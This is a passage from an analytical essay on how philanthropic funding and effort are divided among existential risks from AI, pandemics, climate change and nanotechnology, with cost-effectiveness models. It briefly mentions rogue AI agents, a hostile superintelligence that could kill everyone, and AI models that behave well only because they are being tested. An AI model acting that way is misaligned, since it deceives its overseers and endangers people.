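Precautions can also do serious harm, which makes the comparison with an emergency room less apt. A false alarm about a heart attack leads to a few unnecessary tests. Alarm about overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation, and Pinker argues that exaggerated fears helped to drive the nuclear arms race. Applying the rule means counting such harms against a precaution, and they can greatly raise the threshold for taking it.

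Repeated warnings can also erode trust. If experts sounded a public alarm over every danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, about 999 of every 1,000 alarms would appear to be false. A low bar is therefore much easier to defend for deciding which threats to investigate than for deciding when to tell the public that it may be about to die. Investigating costs little and need not frighten anyone. When experts do warn the public, stating the odds may help. In experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people deciding whether to salt icy roads followed advice more often when the forecast included the probability of freezing. However, they could judge the forecaster after the next cold night, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way.

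## How effort is divided among threats, and how it should be

Pinker's idea of a finite budget applies better to money than to anxiety, because a dollar given to one cause can't also be given to another. But budgets can grow, and donors have recently increased their spending on AI, plagues and the climate at the same time. The sums are hard to compare because the figures for climate change include nearly everything people invest in cleaner energy, while those for AI cover little besides charitable grants.

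### Where the money and people are

Climate change gets by far the most effort. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026) puts climate finance at $2.01 trillion in 2024, with a preliminary estimate of $2.06 trillion for 2025. Public bodies, including development banks and state-owned companies, supplied about $760 billion of the 2024 total, and households spent $333 billion. About 95% of the money went into energy, transport, buildings and infrastructure, which people want for reasons besides the climate. Only $64 billion was for adapting to a warmer world.

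Philanthropic funding is a fairer way to compare the threats. Foundations gave $6 billion towards limiting climate change in 2024, and gifts from individuals brought the total to between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion, according to the Packard Foundation's *In conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) puts that total at about 2.1% of charitable giving worldwide.

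For AI, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 grantmakers whose figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Several entries are guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another. The list also leaves out what AI companies spend on making their own models safe, and most government money. In 2023, for example, Britain put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its AI Security Institute.

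*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, roughly estimates that philanthropists spend $1 billion on preventing pandemics, and that all spending aimed at the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion. This spending is hard to separate from other health spending, since a hospital that prepares for influenza is also somewhat better prepared for an engineered plague.

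| Threat | Philanthropy per year | Wider spending per year | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $570 million (2025), $1.85 billion (expected, 2026) | no reliable total | about 1,000 on alignment and control |
| Pandemics | about $1 billion, on prevention of all kinds | probably under $10 billion, on worst cases | no reliable total |
| Climate change | $11.7–18.4 billion (2024), on limiting warming | $2.01 trillion (2024), on cleaner energy, transport and much else | 16.2 million jobs in renewable energy (2023) |
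| Molecular nanotechnology | no reliable total | no reliable total | about one, on strategy (2022) |

The staffing figures are even less comparable than the financial ones. Most of the 16.2 million people in renewable energy build, install or run equipment, while the 1,000 in AI are mostly researchers. The estimate for nanotechnology comes from Ben Snodin of Rethink Priorities, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* suggests the number should be at least two or three.

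### Has AI taken money from the other threats?

If AI were taking money from biosecurity, the shift would probably show up at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds both. It accounts for more than half of Manifund's 2026 total. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million over the same period, and then to more than $150 million by September 2026.

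Biosecurity received about 18 cents for every dollar that went to AI in 2024 and about 15 cents in 2026, although the 2026 biosecurity figure covers only part of the year. Biosecurity has roughly kept its share of a much larger budget. It might have grown faster if AI had been less pressing, but AI may also have helped it, since the fear that people will learn to make pathogens from chatbots is a reason to fund biosecurity.

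One clear case of a funder narrowing its focus came in August 2026, when EA Funds, which manages charitable funds for donors in the effective altruism movement, replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. EA Funds said the new one would support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI, because EA Funds saw fewer opportunities in those areas and had little expertise in them. But according to *Closing the LTFF*, the old fund closed because its managers had decided to step back, so the change was not simply a decision to move money to AI. The new fund also started small, with about $1 million, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving put into biosecurity that year.

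The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives most of its money to reduce risks from AI, moved slightly the other way in 2026 by opening a special round for climate change. It set aside $2 million to $4 million for this round, compared with the $63 million it recommended in its main round.

Funders also leave fields for reasons unrelated to rival threats. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private supporters of work on nuclear weapons, announced in 2021 that it would withdraw, after an outside evaluation cast doubt on whether it could reach its main goal. For climate projects in poor countries, aid cuts are a more obvious explanation for a shortage of money than competition from AI. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) reports that official development aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record, and that the United States accounted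 for 70% of the fall. Climate finance for the least developed countries had already dropped by 21% the year before.

Work on one threat is more likely to draw people away from the others than to draw money away. A foundation can double its grants in a year, but a biologist who retrains to work on AI no longer has time to work on vaccines. 80,000 Hours began by recommending work on global poverty, later added factory farming and future generations, and now calls AI "the key thing to focus on today". Some of its readers presumably chose AI over another of these causes, though nobody seems to have counted them.

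### A few donors, and perhaps many more

So few people fund work on AI risk and biosecurity that one household's decisions can reshape either field. Most of the money Coefficient Giving spends comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplied nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round this year, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supplied the rest.

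In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to this concentration. They argue that the study of existential risk reflects the values of a small, wealthy minority, many of whom hope for space settlement and enhanced humans, and that such a group should not have so much influence over everyone's survival. They want researchers to use surveys and citizens' deliberation to find out what the public thinks. This is a good argument about legitimacy, but it doesn't show whether the donors have chosen badly. If the public set the priorities, the answers would also depend on how the questions were worded, as the polls on extinction show.

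The number of donors may soon grow, but their wealth may not come from more varied sources. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports a projection that wealth from AI companies will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Much of that would come from founders and employees of the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinize. If the value of AI companies fell, funding for that scrutiny would probably fall too, perhaps when it was most needed.

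### What it would mean to remove one risk

A natural way to decide among threats is to ask how much safer humanity would be without each one. Take Ord's figures for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3.33% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for climate change. If the three are independent, people must escape each of them in turn, so the combined risk is

1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.0333)(1 − 0.001) ≈ 13.1%.

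Removing the risk from AI would cut the total risk by 9.7 percentage points, compared with 3.0 points for engineered pandemics and 0.09 for climate change. Each cut is slightly smaller than the risk removed because removing the risk from AI, for example, would not save humanity in futures where a plague would have ended it anyway.

The other threats are fairly small, so they have little effect on how much removing AI's 10% risk would lower the total risk of extinction. If there were a 50% chance that something else would end humanity, removing AI's risk would lower the total by only 5 percentage points.

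The assumption that these risks are independent is doubtful, because the categories overlap. Better vaccines might reduce the risk from AI as well as from pandemics, and lower emissions might reduce the risk from war. If Ord's estimates are roughly right, the arithmetic still shows how much of the total comes from the largest risk.

### Why the largest risk need not get the next dollar

No donor can buy the removal of a whole risk. What matters is how much an extra dollar would achieve, and 80,000 Hours breaks this question into how big a problem is, how solvable it is and how neglected it is. Their product gives the value of the dollar:

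(good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more money) × (% more money per extra dollar).

The last term is largest where few people are already spending. It matters because returns usually diminish, as the first donors fund the most promising projects and later donors fund what remains.

A smaller risk can be the better one to fund. In a hypothetical case, a funder has $20 million to add to one of two fields, and in both a 10% rise in spending would remove one-thousandth of the risk.

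| | AI | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Risk this century | 10% | 3.33% |
| Current spending | $1.8 billion | $200 million |
| Rise in spending from an extra $20 million | 1.1% | 10% |
| Fraction of the risk removed | 0.011% | 0.1% |
| Fall in the risk, in percentage points | 0.0011 | 0.0033 |

In this example, AI is three times as dangerous as pandemics but already has nine times the funding, so extra money does three times as much good against pandemics. That advantage would disappear if spending on pandemics reached $600 million, a third of the amount spent on AI. When two problems are equally solvable and returns diminish in this way, the best division funds each threat in proportion to its risk.

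The rule is hard to apply to real spending because the answer depends on which spending is counted. If the relevant figure for worst-case pandemics is nearly $10 billion, as 80,000 Hours thinks it might be, then AI is the more neglected threat and should get the next dollar. If only grants from the foundations that worry about extinction are counted, pandemics could be the more neglected threat.

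Climate change is estimated to pose a hundredth of the extinction risk that AI does, but it receives several times as much philanthropic money. Donors concerned only with extinction therefore have a reason to give elsewhere. This doesn't justify governments spending less on the climate, because most of their spending protects people from floods, heat and hunger that would not cause extinction.

### Solvability and timing

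Differences in how solvable the problems are could easily outweigh all of this. 80,000 Hours calls pandemics unusually solvable. Laboratories could regularly sequence genetic material in waste water and raise the alarm if any of it grew exponentially, even if it came from a new germ. Governments could stockpile good masks for essential workers and fit buildings with ultraviolet lamps that sterilise the air. These measures would slow a pathogen whether it came from an animal, a terrorist or an AI. Superintelligence has no equivalent list of measures that most experts would expect to work.

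Work on AI risk may also lack people who can use money more than it lacks money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and EA Funds thinks the field has too few organisations and founders. If they are right, extra grants may achieve little until there are more good projects, and a large increase in funding could worsen the shortage. Coefficient Giving nevertheless says money is worth more to organisations now than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Both arguments can hold, since early money is valuable if it builds organisations but much less so if it only raises salaries at existing ones.

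The case for acting early is also stronger when a danger might arrive soon. Coefficient Giving believes that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years, which would make this a poor time to save money for later. By contrast, Snodin guessed that the most advanced form of nanotechnology had a 20–70% chance of being possible at all and a 4–5% chance of existing by 2040. A researcher who began work on it now might spend decades on plans that the eventual technology made irrelevant.

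People would probably see dangerous nanotechnology coming. One contributor to the forum discussion *Is nanotechnology such as APM important for EAs to work on* cites Open Philanthropy's 2015 review, whose interviewees thought a close observer would be very unlikely to miss a sudden advance in atomically precise manufacturing (APM), unless a government made it in secret. So it may be cheaper to wait for progress and then spend heavily. But that plan requires a close observer, and the field could lose its only full-time strategist. Paying two or three people to keep watch seems sensible even for someone who thinks the danger is remote.

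### How a dangerous world makes safety less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad found a less obvious problem with spending money to prevent extinction. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he challenged the idea that the work is most valuable if the world is very dangerous. His simplest model gives every century that humanity survives the same value, v, and every century the same risk of extinction, r. People who get through this century can then expect a future worth

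v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v ÷ r,

counting the century they have just survived. Suppose somebody lowers this century's risk by an absolute amount d, without changing the risk in later centuries. That raises the chance of reaching this future by d, so the reduction is worth

d × v ÷ r.

Doubling r halves the value, because in a more dangerous world something else will probably kill a rescued humanity sooner.

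| Risk in every century | Value of surviving this century | Value of cutting this century's risk by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | 0.005v |
| 10% | 10v | 0.01v |
| 1% | 100v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 1,000v | 1v |

Eliminating this century's risk would be worth only r × v ÷ r = v, the value of a single century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. That is far less than the astronomical stakes some longtermists describe.

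In this model, work on each threat is worth less when there are more threats. Adding a danger that nobody can reduce raises the total risk, r, so every other project protects a shorter expected future. The result is different if r is high because of the threat a project addresses, since a larger threat may allow larger reductions. A project that removes a fixed fraction of the total risk has the same value however large that risk is.

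Economic growth doesn't fix the usual argument. If each century is worth a constant amount v more than the last, the future is more valuable, and a cut of d in the risk is worth d × v ÷ r², where r is the risk per century. Doubling the risk therefore reduces the value of the cut by three-quarters, because the most valuable centuries are the latest ones, which a dangerous world is least likely to reach.

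Published estimates of cost-effectiveness can change greatly if extinction risk stays high in later centuries. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that extinction would eliminate 10¹⁶ years of life, equivalent to 10 billion people living on Earth for a million years. If the risk were 1 in 6 in every century, as Ord estimates the total risk to be in this one, surviving this century would add only six centuries on average, or 6 × 10¹² years of life. The cost of saving a year of life would rise about 1,700-fold, from 13 cents to roughly $220 on their most favourable risk estimate and from $1,600 to about $2.7 million on their least favourable.

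Thorstad's argument does less damage to the case for preventing extinction among people who care mainly about those alive today. With 8 billion people in the world, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves 8 million lives on average, regardless of what happens in the distant future. The argument also doesn't help a donor choose between AI and pathogens, because in the model equal reductions in either risk have equal value. It matters most to someone choosing between preventing extinction and a cause such as preventing malaria.

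### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which people have gained the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. If the risk falls to a low level, s, after this period, a cut today is worth d × v ÷ s. For example, if the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one, a 0.1-percentage-point cut today is worth 10v, about 2,000 times its value if the risk stayed at 20%.

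The reply only works if the danger ends soon.

| How long the risk stays at 20% per century before falling to 0.01% | Value of cutting this century's risk by 0.1 points |
|---|---|
| This century only | 10v |
| 10 centuries | 1.3v |
| 20 centuries | 0.15v |
| 50 centuries | 0.005v |

The risk also has to fall steeply. If it fell to 1% after this century instead of 0.01%, the cut would be worth 0.1v, a hundredth as much.

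People who expect the risk of extinction to fall offer several reasons. Settlements on other planets would mean that no single disaster could kill everyone. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as they have on clean air. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled this argument mathematically in 2020. People might also become wiser, or a well-behaved superintelligence might protect them from other threats.

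Thorstad doubts that these would lower the risk far enough or soon enough. Self-sufficient settlements are probably a long way off, and distance may not protect them from a hostile AI that can also travel. Aschenbrenner's model ties danger to how much people consume, which fits climate change better than AI or engineered plagues. The list of threats has grown since 1945, which doesn't suggest that wisdom is catching up with technology, although a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk.

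Of these possibilities, a protective superintelligence matters most for how effort should be divided. If it could end the time of perils, making AI safe would permanently lower the other risks too. That would justify giving AI a much larger share of effort than its share of this century's risk. But it requires a second large assumption, that people could build such a system and trust it permanently, even though any system powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also cause one.

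Defenders of longtermism can reply that they don't need to be confident that the danger will end this century. If there is a 1% chance that it will, with the 0.01% risk afterwards, the same 0.1-point cut is worth at least 0.1v, 20 times its value if the risk never falls. The arithmetic is correct, but the case then depends on an unlikely scenario with a very large payoff, and nobody has evidence about the risk of extinction in the fourth millennium. The case for reducing the risk is stronger when it rests on the 8 billion people who would die.

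### Preparing for several threats at once

Some measures protect against several threats at once. Nuclear war, a volcanic eruption and several simultaneous heatwaves could all ruin harvests around the world, and a country with plenty of stored food would be safer in each case. Storage alone would not be enough after a large nuclear war, because smoke might darken the sky for years and the world holds only a few months' supply of grain. The engineer David Denkenberger and his colleagues have therefore studied foods that need little sunlight, such as seaweed, sugar from wood and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

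*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, helps explain where general measures work best. For people to go extinct, a disaster has to start, spread across the world and then kill everyone:

risk of extinction = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it kills everyone, if it is global).

If each of these three stages has a 10% chance, the risk is 0.1%, and halving any one of them halves the total. Preventing a disaster from starting usually requires detailed knowledge of that particular danger. Keeping some people alive at the end varies less from one disaster to the next, since survivors always need food, water and a way to rebuild.

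General measures look weaker when one risk is much larger than the others. On Ord's figures, a measure that removed 1% of each of the three risks would lower their total by about 0.13 percentage points, only about a third more than removing 1% of the AI risk alone. A project that removed 1.3% of the AI risk and nothing else would do just as well. If all three risks were equally large, a specialised project would have to remove about 3% of one of them to match the general measure.

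General preparedness is easier to justify for global catastrophes than for extinction. AI dominates most estimates of extinction risk, but war, pandemics and failed harvests contribute substantially to the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Stored grain would save many lives in such a disaster, but a superintelligence trying to kill everyone could destroy it.

Stronger institutions could help before a disaster becomes global. A government that can quickly distribute masks can probably also distribute food, and a hotline between two hostile powers might help whether the emergency is a missile launch, a laboratory leak or a swarm of AI agents. The Doomsday Clock's board had this kind of shared protection in mind when it complained about the loss of international cooperation. But "institutions" is a broad category, and most projects to improve them have no measurable effect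 on extinction risk. Some could do harm. The Soviet Union used its strong state to run the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### Hazards and vulnerabilities

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018) that researchers pay too much attention to hazards, such as an asteroid or a virus, and too little to vulnerability and exposure. Vulnerability is whatever makes a society easy to damage, and exposure is how much of it the hazard can reach. An earthquake that could destroy a city of badly built houses would kill nobody in an empty desert. Civilisation might also end in a "boring" way, through ordinary failures that make one another harder to fix, which a list of spectacular events would leave out.

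On this view, a list of threats can hide what they have in common. If the world depends on a few countries for most of its exported maize, it is vulnerable whether drought, war or disease disrupts those exports. Reducing that dependence would lower several risks, including unforeseen ones that a campaign against a named hazard might not address.

Cremer and Kemp make a similar complaint about "simplistic, threat-based models", which they think push the field away from best practice in disaster risk reduction and climate science. They also warn of "response risk", the chance that a remedy for one catastrophe will cause another. Assigning each threat to a separate team makes such mistakes more likely. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere looks better to someone who studies only warming than to someone who must also plan for a war that stops the spraying.

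The argument is strongest for climate change, where the damage from a given drought depends heavily on wealth, trade and competent government. It also works well for pandemics, since crowded housing and poor hospitals make any outbreak worse. It is less convincing for dangers that could overwhelm almost any society. A mirror bacterium that infected most plants and animals would threaten rich and poor countries alike, and not creating it would be a much surer protection than making food supplies sturdier.

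An adversary that can plan, unlike a drought, looks for the weakest point in a food system, so fixing one weakness may only move the attack to the next. Hardening software still helps, because finding another flaw takes time and effort. But if an AI were far more capable than society's defenders, some weakness would always remain, so controlling the hazard itself would matter more.

The list of vulnerabilities is also no shorter than the list of hazards. Food, electricity, finance, hospitals, public trust and computer networks can all fail, and somebody has to decide which to strengthen first. That decision requires estimating which hazards are likely and how badly each would damage these systems, so studying vulnerabilities can't replace studying hazards.

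Efforts against engineered plagues, AI and climate change could share a grain reserve and an emergency hotline, but preventing each disaster requires people who understand its cause. To stop someone from making a plague, companies that sell DNA need biologists who can recognise a dangerous order even when the customer has disguised it. Finding out whether an AI model behaves well only because it is being tested requires access to the model and skill in machine learning. Cutting emissions from a steelworks mostly takes engineering and money.
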